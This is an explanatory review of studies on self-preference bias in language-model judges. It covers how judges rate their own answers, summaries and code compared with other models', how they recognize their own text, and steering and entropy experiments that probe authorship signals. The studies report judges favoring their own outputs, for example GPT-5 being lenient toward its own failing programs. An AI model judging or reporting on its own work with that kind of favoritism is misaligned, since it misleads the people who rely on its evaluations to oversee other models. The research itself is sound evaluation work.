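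On the MMLU questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65.4% and for other models' wrong answers with 42.1%, an excess of 23.3 points. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries with a probability of 47.2% and for other models' inferior summaries with 70.0%, so its excess is −22.8 points. Without that comparison, the 47.2% would look like a serious bias.

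They applied this test to reruns of four earlier studies, with 37,448 pairs in all. The four were the studies by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues, the summarization study by Panickssery and colleagues, and an experiment on disguising authorship in answers to reading-comprehension questions. They found that judging errors of this kind account for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

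That number equals the average percentage reduction over the 50 results outside summarization, and some of those reductions exceed 100%. For example, Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong MMLU answers 18.7% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 31.3% of the time, which counts as a reduction of 167%. Such cases raise the average, but one judge's bias against its own answers cannot explain another judge's favoritism. With every reduction capped at 100%, the average is about 85%.

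Of the 54 combinations of judge and task in the main results, 21 have an excess of zero or less, including 7 of the 11 judges on math. In another 28, the excess is positive and statistically significant, but even there the baseline removes about three quarters of the original rate on average. Bad judging therefore accounts for most, but not all, of what earlier studies counted as unearned self-preference. The rest is concentrated in certain judges.

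The same data resolve the apparent contradiction about size. The table below covers the Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the rival in every case. The excess, in percentage points, is the first rate minus the second.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
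| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The 0.5B model judges at chance, whoever wrote the answer. Larger judges reject more bad answers, both their own and other models', but they improve faster on other models' answers. The 32B judge wrongly picks its own worse answer about twice as often as it picks another model's. Larger judges thus make fewer errors overall, as Chen, Wang and colleagues found, but a larger share of the remaining errors depends on who wrote the answer. On MMLU, the Qwen judges' excess also rises with each increase in model size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 at 72B.

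A judge that solves the problem again and repeats its mistake could still show an excess, because the replacement may contain a different mistake. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over math, factual questions and code, the excess was still 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. It was zero or less for the other eight judges. A shared belief about the final answer therefore can't fully explain the excess in those three judges, and something in the reasoning or wording that leads to the answer must also matter.

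### How far to trust the baseline

In these reruns, models supplied the reference verdicts for open-ended tasks. The three panel members agreed only moderately on AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness (0.60 to 0.68 after correcting for chance), and GPT-5 alone judged which summaries were better. A wrong verdict should distort both terms in the subtraction in a similar way, so part of the error should cancel, but we can't tell how much without human verdicts.

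The matching is also rough. It ensures that the judge's answer and its replacement both lost to the same rival, but one may have lost narrowly and the other badly. Across judges and tasks, a judge's own win rate correlated at 0.85 with that of the models supplying its replacements, so the two were similar on average. Summarization is a likely exception. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. GPT-4 may have voted for their losing summaries so often because they were better than its own. Its −22.8 points therefore do not establish that it disfavors itself, but they do undermine the claim that its 47.2% was favoritism.

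Replacements from the judge's own family could also be a problem. If a judge favors models in that family, their answers raise the baseline and hide part of the self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues removed these replacements and found little change.

The subtraction shows that a judge errs on other models' answers too, but calling the judge "unsure" is an interpretation, because a judge can err with complete confidence. A partial check measured how evenly the judge's probability was split between the two answers. Judges that were unsure about their own losing answers were about equally unsure about other models' losing answers, with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that a judge's confidence depends more on the difficulty of the question than on which model wrote the answer.

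The main limitation today is that nearly all the judges are older models, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. The strongest of them also had the fewest losing answers to analyze. Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 on math, so its 20-point excess there is statistically significant but imprecise.

### Pairs of equal quality

A researcher can compare only equally good answers instead of correcting for quality afterwards. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* with 20 judges, each of which answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

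To check the pairing, three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality without knowing who had written them. The automatic method agreed with the experts on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample selected to contain many close calls. The two scoring models' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66, and for about half the answers they differed by more than 0.25, the largest gap the method treats as a tie.

For each judge, the study measured how often the judge picked its own answer over an equally good one in both presentation orders. It then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, so it favored itself by 31 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 favored itself by 23 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer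 in only 19% of pairs against a baseline of 42%, so it disfavored itself by 23 points. Eight judges favored themselves, nine disfavored themselves and three were close to neutral.

Yang and colleagues also gave each of the 20 models 100 easy pairs, in which one answer had scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other. Seven models picked the better answer in fewer than 80% of these pairs, and four of the seven did little better than chance. Of the other 13, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavored their own by more than 8 points, and three fell in between. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its accuracy on the easy pairs predicted whether it favored or disfavored its own answers.

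The baseline doesn't remove a judge's general style preferences, although Yang and colleagues present it as removing both those and position bias. Their definition includes each pair of third-party answers with either answer as the designated one, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs in which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It measures the judge's consistency, not its preferences. If a judge favors bulleted lists and writes in bulleted lists, its own answers will beat equally good ones, and subtracting the baseline won't remove that advantage. The results show that capable judges lean both toward and against their own answers when quality is similar, but they can't show whether a judge is reacting to its own work or to a style that other models share.

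### Accepting a correction

A judge that favors its own work might also reject valid corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, such as one to write entirely in capital letters, and the checker confirmed that a small edit fixed the violation without breaking anything else. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation that included the draft but didn't mention who wrote it.

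This design has two advantages over most judging experiments. The deterministic checker confirms that the edit is an improvement by the test's standard, and the author sees its actual writing history instead of a label. The study covered 85 drafts by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and each model made each decision three times.

Authors rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the study found no sign that authors defend their drafts. In an earlier pilot with 27 drafts, authors and outside models both accepted 84.0% of the edits. When authors rejected a valid edit, they nearly always named a flaw in it (38 of 39 cases) and almost never said they preferred the original, but a stated reason is weak evidence of what produced the decision.

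Guey and Bougault acknowledge that the comparison is flawed because the outside model was always a different model with its own standards. Author models rejected between 14% and 18% of corrections in all four families, while outside models rejected between 9% and 44%. A strict outside model would hide an author model's reluctance to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points, which is larger than many of the effects in this literature. They selected mid-sized models because the strongest ones make too few mistakes on IFEval. The edits also concerned mechanical rules that leave little room for taste. The result is good evidence against a large effect in this kind of revision, but little evidence about strong judges comparing essays.

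### Which judges still favor themselves

Small open models show little self-preference once researchers account for bad judging. Qwen 2.5 models of 3B or less had no excess self-preference on AlpacaEval, and Llama 3.2 3B had none on math, factual questions or code. The larger Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.3 70B had an excess on several tasks. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Gemma 2 9B had the largest excess on AlpacaEval, at 22.9 points. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was lenient toward its own failing programs, even on tests that a rival had also failed. This fits the pattern of a capable judge that makes few errors but makes a disproportionate share of them on its own work.

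The best evidence on more recent judges comes from medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used an existing set of 620 clinical questions that American physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered every question. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with the names of the models that wrote them hidden. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

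On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions closer to the top than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges did this, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. When the models ranked simulated patient consultations instead of single answers, the gap shrank to between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, depending on the length of the conversation.

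Neither answer quality nor random ranking easily explains why all eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Every judge ranked the same answers, so a good answer ranks higher with all of them. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer in the middle on average. It would seem to favor itself if its answers were weak and to disfavor itself if they were strong, and these errors would roughly cancel across eight models of varying quality. However, Ansari and colleagues had no reference verdict, so they cannot say how often a model was right about its own answer and the other judges were wrong. They also cannot rule out that a model ranked its answer higher because it agreed with the clinical opinions in it.

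Even setting aside the differences in models and tasks, these results are compatible with the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavors itself, because the two studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared a judge's own answers with other answers, while Ansari and colleagues compared a judge's assessments of its own answers with other judges' assessments of them. A model may prefer another model's style to its own and still judge its own more favorably than other judges do.

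Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no favoritism on average when they tested recent models on material that contained none of the judges' own writing. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the 20 most useful ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. Each model made 30 selections. These were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

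The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, without labels. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After a regression adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, judges still rated their own selections 0.18 points higher. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores. Excluding them reduced the difference to 0.003 points, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

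Dropping judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, so Chae and colleagues also analyzed all ten with a model that let the effect differ from judge to judge. The average was again not significantly different from zero, but the effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, depending on the criterion. An average of zero therefore doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased, since some may favor their own selections while others mark them down.

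## Testing whether a judge recognizes its own text and whether that drives its preference

Some judges still favor their own outputs after researchers have accounted for quality and bad judging. One explanation is that a judge recognizes its own writing and therefore rates it higher. To support this explanation, a researcher has to show both that the judge can recognize its own text and that this recognition changes its verdicts.

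### The recognition hypothesis

Panickssery and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024. They took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets. XSUM pairs BBC stories with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail pairs stories with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarized the articles, and the datasets supplied human summaries. They matched the punctuation and capitalization of the machine summaries to the human ones so that formatting wouldn't reveal the author.

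Each model then judged its own summaries and those of other models and people, in pairs and one at a time, with separate prompts for preference and authorship.

When shown summaries in pairs, GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. It gave the right answer an average probability of 0.67 on XSUM and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed between 0.48 and 0.54. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 changed its answer for every pair when the order of the two summaries was swapped, so its score there reflects only position. GPT-4 also had the strongest self-preference, at 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail.

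GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were all best at telling their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 could not tell its own from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. When shown one summary at a time, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance at recognizing its own. It answered "no" to almost every summary, including its own, but gave "yes" a somewhat higher probability when the summary was its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes" regardless of who wrote the summary.

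Three models are too few to show that recognition and preference go together, so the team changed the models' recognition ability by fine-tuning them, or training them further on new examples. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs from 500 articles, labeled with the correct answer to "which did you write?", and tested them on the other 500. They report that both models passed 90% accuracy. Their results table supports this for GPT-3.5, which scored 0.90 on XSUM and 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail after training on the same dataset, but Llama 2 never scored above 0.79 after this training.

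GPT-3.5's self-preference rose to 0.90 and 0.97, although none of the training examples involved judging quality. The effect also carried over between datasets. After training on XSUM, GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 for recognition and 0.75 for self-preference on CNN/DailyMail. Across all the fine-tuned models, the relationship between the two scores was nearly linear.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning might raise self-preference for reasons unrelated to recognition. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues also trained models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. They trained others to always answer "1" or to answer randomly. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which the team took as evidence against a hidden common cause. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores on CNN/DailyMail after training on the same dataset.

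| Training task | Self-recognition | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick own summary (500 articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Pick longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always answer "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control models suggest another explanation for the line. Training on length has no obvious connection to authorship, yet it cut both scores to below 0.2. If GPT-3.5's summaries were usually the shorter ones, a model that had learned to pick the longer summary regardless of the question would score low on both. Likewise, a model trained to pick its own summary might keep picking it when prompted for its preference, since the two prompts share most of their wording. Recognition and preference scores would then rise together because the model gives the same answer to both questions.

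After training on XSUM pairs, GPT-3.5 also did better on the yes-or-no question about single summaries, which shows that it learned more than a habit specific to questions about pairs. Its score on that question rose from 0.58 to 0.78 against human summaries, but only from 0.50 to 0.52 against GPT-4's.

The team also considered reverse causation, in which a model identifies its own summaries because they are better. They had judges compare summaries by the fine-tuned models with summaries by the originals, leaving out training runs that had ruined the model's writing. The fine-tuned models' summaries scored 0.46 on average, slightly worse than even, so better writing can't explain the rise in self-preference. But this test doesn't show how a model decides which summary it wrote. It might pick whichever one it rates higher.

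In a third experiment, each summary in the preference prompt was labeled with its author, either correctly or with the names swapped. On XSUM, swapping the names lowered GPT-4's preference for its own summaries from 0.73 to 0.32, and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. The swap did not affect Llama 2's preference on either dataset. But a judge whose preference changes with the labels may still be unable to recognize its own text when there are no labels.

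The correlation across fine-tuned models shows that self-recognition and self-preference tend to rise together with training, but not that a judge without that fine-tuning favors its own text because it recognizes it. Evidence from individual pairs of summaries is mixed. After training on 500 XSUM articles, the correlation on XSUM between GPT-3.5's confidence that it wrote a summary and its confidence that the summary was better rose from 0.41 to 0.74, but Llama 2's fell from 0.73 to 0.58.

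Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence and say that full proof would require tools for examining a model's internals. They also had no reference verdicts on quality. The later rerun by Roytburg and colleagues undercut the claim that GPT-4 favored its own inferior summaries on XSUM.

### Picking the best answer instead of its own

If a model answers "which did you write?" by choosing the better text, the recognition test is a second preference test. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found a pattern consistent with this in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*. Borrowing the idea of the security questions a bank might use to confirm a customer's identity, they had ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, write questions whose answers were meant to help them distinguish themselves from other models. One question asked for the first three words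 that come to mind after "ocean", with a reason for each.

All ten models then answered the questions, with prompts that didn't reveal the purpose. The team removed answers that named a model or company. They then gave each model a question with two, three or five answers and asked it to pick the one it had written. Each model gave more than 45,000 verdicts.

To compare results across different numbers of answers, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a random score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score for its own answer comes from one with mean X and the same variance. With two answers, the difference between the scores has mean X and variance 2, so

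P(picks own answer) = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If X is 0, the model is guessing. A model that picks its own answer from two 62% of the time has an X of about 0.43, and should pick it from five about 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. For many of the models, the results for two, three and five answers agreed reasonably well with this formula.

When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus chose its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model guessing at random would score 50%, so GPT-3.5 must have been responding to something that favored Opus. Weaker models generally picked stronger models' answers, and the resulting ranking resembled public benchmark rankings, with GPT-4 as the main exception. The overall pattern remained when the team instead asked the models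 which answer they preferred.

This would also explain why Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from GPT-4's in the earlier study. If a weak model picks the best text as its own, it will often pick another model's. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes from training. Developers train chat models to produce answers that people rate highly, so the answer a model would rate highest may also be the one it treats as its own. They did not test this explanation, and they had no independent measure of which answers were best.

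Some high scores came from obvious clues. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment or an enthusiastic remark, and Opus often began by saying that, as an AI, it could not do what the question asked. With answers limited to 100 words, Opus picked its own 75% of the time when the answer contained such a refusal and 62% when it had neither a refusal nor an opening remark. Llama 3 70B picked its own 80% of the time when the answer had an opening remark and 67% when it had neither. The 62% and 67% scores might reflect recognition, but these were strong models, so they could have gotten the same results by picking the best answer.

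Position bias made the scores harder to interpret. Opus favored the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position bias with two answers but favored the last ones with three or five. Longer answers strengthened the bias. The team showed the answers in many orders but found that no single correction for position would work across all these conditions.

### Why the question format matters

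In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words, on topics such as remote work and renewable energy. The models then tried to identify the author of each text from a list of all ten names. They were right 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, no better than guessing.

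But the guesses strongly favored GPT and Claude models, which received 94% of them on the shorter texts and 98% on the longer ones despite having written only 40% of the texts. Five models named themselves at least once on the shorter texts, and four did on the longer ones.

To choose itself from a list of names, a model must know its own name as well as its own style. Training data usually predates a model's release, so the name may be missing from it. In one written explanation, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet. Reputation also affects the choice. The explanations often linked good writing to GPT and Claude, and GPT-5 attributed the phrase "not merely" to Claude although Gemini had used it most. When Bai and colleagues asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models named the right family every time. The tenth, GLM-4.5, called itself Claude half the time.

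Asking a model whether "you" wrote a text avoids the problem of names, but accuracy can mislead when few of the texts are the model's own. Bai and colleagues also showed each model all 1,000 texts of a given length and asked whether it had written each one. Only a tenth of the texts were its own, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones. The lowest score, 11.4%, is close to the 10% a model would get by always answering "yes".

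A model that scores below 90% may still be able to recognize its own text. Suppose a model says "yes" to 50% of its own texts and to 12% of the others. It clearly separates the two groups, but its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 84%, lower than if it had always said "no". The F1 score is more informative here. It combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of its own texts that the model identifies, and it is high only when both are high. This model would get an F1 score of 0.39, and one that always said "yes" would get 0.18. All ten models in the experiment scored below 0.30, which is better evidence than their accuracy that they recognized little.

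A yes-or-no answer can still miss a small difference in probability. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 for its own text and 0.01 for another's, it will nearly always answer "no" to both. GPT-4 behaved somewhat like this in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, who compared the probabilities. Bai and colleagues used only the written answers, so they could not detect such a difference. They also showed each text without the request that had produced it, whereas the summary experiments included the article, so a model could compare the summary with what it would have written. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained commercial models not to claim authorship.

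When a model must pick which of two texts it wrote, it can't deny writing both. But it can choose by quality or length without recognizing its own text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the effect of length in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They found that Llama 3 8B at first appeared to distinguish its text from that of other models on three of four datasets, but most of this ability disappeared when they cut all texts to the same length. The model could still distinguish its text from human text.

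Recognition tests, like preference tests, depend on which alternatives are used. A model that can only tell AI text from human text will still pass a recognition test if the alternatives are human. Ackerman and Panickssery showed Llama 3 8B single texts, asked whether it had written each one, and counted how often it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for a human one. It did so 52% to 66% of the time across four datasets, significantly more often than chance on three of them. The base model, which has had no chat training, scored between 48% and 50%.

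Using human text as the alternative also limits what a recent test of many models can show. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 15 abilities, one of which was self-recognition. Each model continued a 128-character passage, and the test paired its continuation with the human original. The model saw one such pair with the authors labeled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", then had to say which entity it was. In another task, it had to match the texts in a new pair to the same two entities.

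Chance was 50% on these tasks, and the three people in a pilot got every recognition item right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all 15 abilities. The tasks are a weak test of self-recognition, because a model can solve the matching task by comparing writing styles without identifying either as its own, and the other task only requires telling machine text from human text. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest judges now in use.

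### A direction for authorship inside Llama 3

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, may contain information about authorship that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers with access to the activations can look for that information.

Ackerman and Panickssery searched for such information in Llama 3 8B. They collected 290 pairs of human and model texts for which the model had correctly identified both authors. For each text, they recorded the activations just before the model answered, then subtracted the average for human texts from the average for the model's own texts. This gave them a *direction*, a pattern of activation that is stronger when the model is about to say it wrote a text. They removed the parts of the direction related to producing particular answer words, such as "yes", "A" or "I".

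Adding this direction to the activations in the middle layers made the model claim to have written every text in the test, regardless of the author, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. For example, the unmodified model attributed a news report on election lawsuits to a journalist, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!" Adding the direction at the layer where it worked best had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task, but subtracting it had a modest effect.

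These changes could affect the answer without affecting how the model processes the text, so the team tried adding the direction only to the tokens of the text under judgment. This also changed the model's verdict, both with single texts and with pairs. In the reverse test, removing the direction just before the answer reduced the share of texts the model claimed as its own from about 50% to under 30%.

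The direction clearly influences claims of authorship, but it may represent something broader than "I wrote this". The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. Since the team built it by contrasting the model's text with human text, it could represent the usual style of a chat assistant. Its natural strength predicted the model's answers only weakly, with absolute correlations of roughly 0.11 to 0.14. Removing it from the text itself lowered the probability of the correct answer in only 53% to 58% of cases, so the model must use other information too.

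### More certain predictions on its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a sign of authorship that does not require asking the model anything. They measured *entropy*, the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain, and about 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and nothing else is possible.

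Five chat models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this was true of every model, it can't be explained by one model writing text that is easier for all the models to predict. The difference held when the team told all the models to write as a pirate or as a scientist.

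The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. To see when it develops, the team examined publicly released checkpoints from successive stages of training OLMo 3 32B, an open model. The base model showed essentially no difference. After training on example conversations, the model had lower entropy on its own text only when it appeared as the assistant's turn. Further training on people's preferences extended the effect to text in the user's turn and to text outside a conversation.

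Part of the mechanism seems to involve surprise, which is how unlikely the latest token was under the model's predictions. A model's own text contains few high-surprise tokens, and G. and Lindsey identified internal activations that track surprise. Pushing these activations toward low surprise lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them toward high surprise raised it. A model could therefore become more certain on its own text without representing who wrote it. G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but it is safer to call it a trace of authorship, meaning information in the model's predictions from which an observer could often infer the author.

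### Claims made as the default assistant

In a companion study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) examined how such a trace relates to what a model says about authorship. G. gave Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries and recorded the probability that it claimed to have written each one. This probability averaged between 0.85 and 0.88 for its own summaries at ordinary settings and near zero for human ones. But it was about as high for summaries written by the model's own base model, so these claims don't identify the author precisely.

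Low entropy alone can't explain the claims of authorship either. The model predicted famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, with very low entropy, but correctly denied writing them.

G. then had the model write summaries as 22 characters and judge them as each character and as its default assistant. The assistant claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. It was generally less likely to claim a character's text the more its entropy on that text exceeded the character's (a correlation of −0.81).

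The characters judged one another's text asymmetrically. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. For distinctive characters like these, the best guide to whether a character would claim a text was how much lower the text's entropy was for the judging character than for the default assistant. G. also tried comparing against each of the other characters instead of the assistant, but none worked as consistently.

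One interpretation is that the model answers "did you write this?" by judging whether the text fits its current character better than it fits the default assistant. G. offers this as speculation, since the evidence is mostly correlations in one model. If it is right, "you" in an authorship question refers to a style of speaking that the prompt can change, and a judge given an unusual role might deny writing text that it would otherwise identify as its own.

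### A trace of authorship and a report of it

These studies measure different things, and a model can have one without the other. In Ackerman and Panickssery's experiments, the base model also showed more activity along the authorship direction when it read the chat model's text than when it read human text. This activity went along with claims of authorship only in the chat model, so the base model had a signal that it did not use in its answers.

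G. and Lindsey tested more directly whether the trace and the report share a mechanism. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but sometimes inserted the start of an answer, such as "Haggis is". After the model finished the answer, they asked it whether someone had inserted the beginning. In five subject areas where it reliably detected the insertion, it assigned the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

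The team then replaced the model's internal record of the user's request with the record from a request specifically about haggis, and left the answer unchanged. The inserted text now matched the request, and the probability that the model reported an insertion fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even when the team made it after the model had finished its answer, so the model must have compared the request with the answer when it reported. Applying only the part of the replacement that involved entropy and surprise did not change the verdict, while applying the rest produced the full effect.

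This separates the trace from reports of inserted text, but not from all reports of authorship. Noticing inserted text involves comparing an answer with a plan, which is different from recognizing a summary seen out of context. In the persona study, pushing Llama 3.1 70B's activations along an entropy-related direction lowered its average probability of claiming a summary from about 0.99 to 0.05, regardless of who wrote it. Most of this effect came from changing activations at the tokens before the summary, and changing them only at the summary's own tokens never made the model claim human text. Entropy-related activations can therefore influence some reports of authorship, but mainly through the surrounding context.

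Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, because the models they tested could not identify their own text. That conclusion is too strong, since an internal trace of authorship could raise a judge's rating of its own text even if the judge answers "no" when asked whether it wrote it. The studies of internal activations don't establish that recognition is the main cause either, because they measured claims of authorship and certainty about the next token, not verdicts on quality. A direct test would add Ackerman and Panickssery's authorship direction to the model's activations while it reads one of two equally good texts, then ask it which is better.

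## Testing familiar wording and authorship labels as causes

A judge could favor its own text without recognizing it. If it scores predictable wording highly, its own text will do well, because a model can easily predict its own phrasing. A judge could also favor a text because the prompt labels it as the judge's own, even when another model wrote it. Researchers can test the first cause by comparing equally predictable texts from different authors, and the second by changing the label while keeping the text the same.

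### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. This equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities.

Suppose a judge reads two answers of three tokens each. It assigns the tokens of the first answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. This means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The judge assigns the tokens of the second answer probabilities of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, which give a perplexity of 8, so the second answer was harder to predict.

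G. and Lindsey measured entropy, which describes a model's uncertainty before the next token appears, whereas perplexity depends on which token appears. Models usually have low perplexity on their own text.

### Do judges simply prefer predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference is a by-product of this familiarity. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Eight of the chatbots served as judges, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of the open model Vicuna.

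They first measured each judge's bias by comparing its choices with human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs, or 94.5%. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 pairs, or 42.4%. The difference between these rates, 0.52, was the largest among the eight judges. The difference would be zero for a judge that erred equally often in both cases, so a constant error rate cannot produce this result.

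Errors in the human votes could still inflate the measured self-preference. If people chose wrongly in 5% of the roughly 2,000 pairs that GPT-4 deserved to win, about 100 of its 278 apparent losses should have been wins. Some of the other losses reflected a preference about style. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, as the judge, preferred its own answer.

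To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between them. Within each group, they compared how often the judge chose a given answer with how often human voters did. Four of the six judges they tested (both Vicuna models, Koala and an OpenAssistant model) favored the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. Several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did too.

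They then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, those four judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. All the judges had lower average perplexity on their own answers, so a preference for predictable text would be enough to make them favor those answers.

The main gap in this evidence is GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for it or for GPT-3.5. The Llama models don't fill the gap, since they judged none of their own answers. The OpenAssistant model also fits the theory poorly. It favored low-perplexity text, and its own text had lower perplexity for it than other models' text did, yet it slightly underrated its own answers compared with the human votes. It may have been too weak a judge for any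 preference to show.

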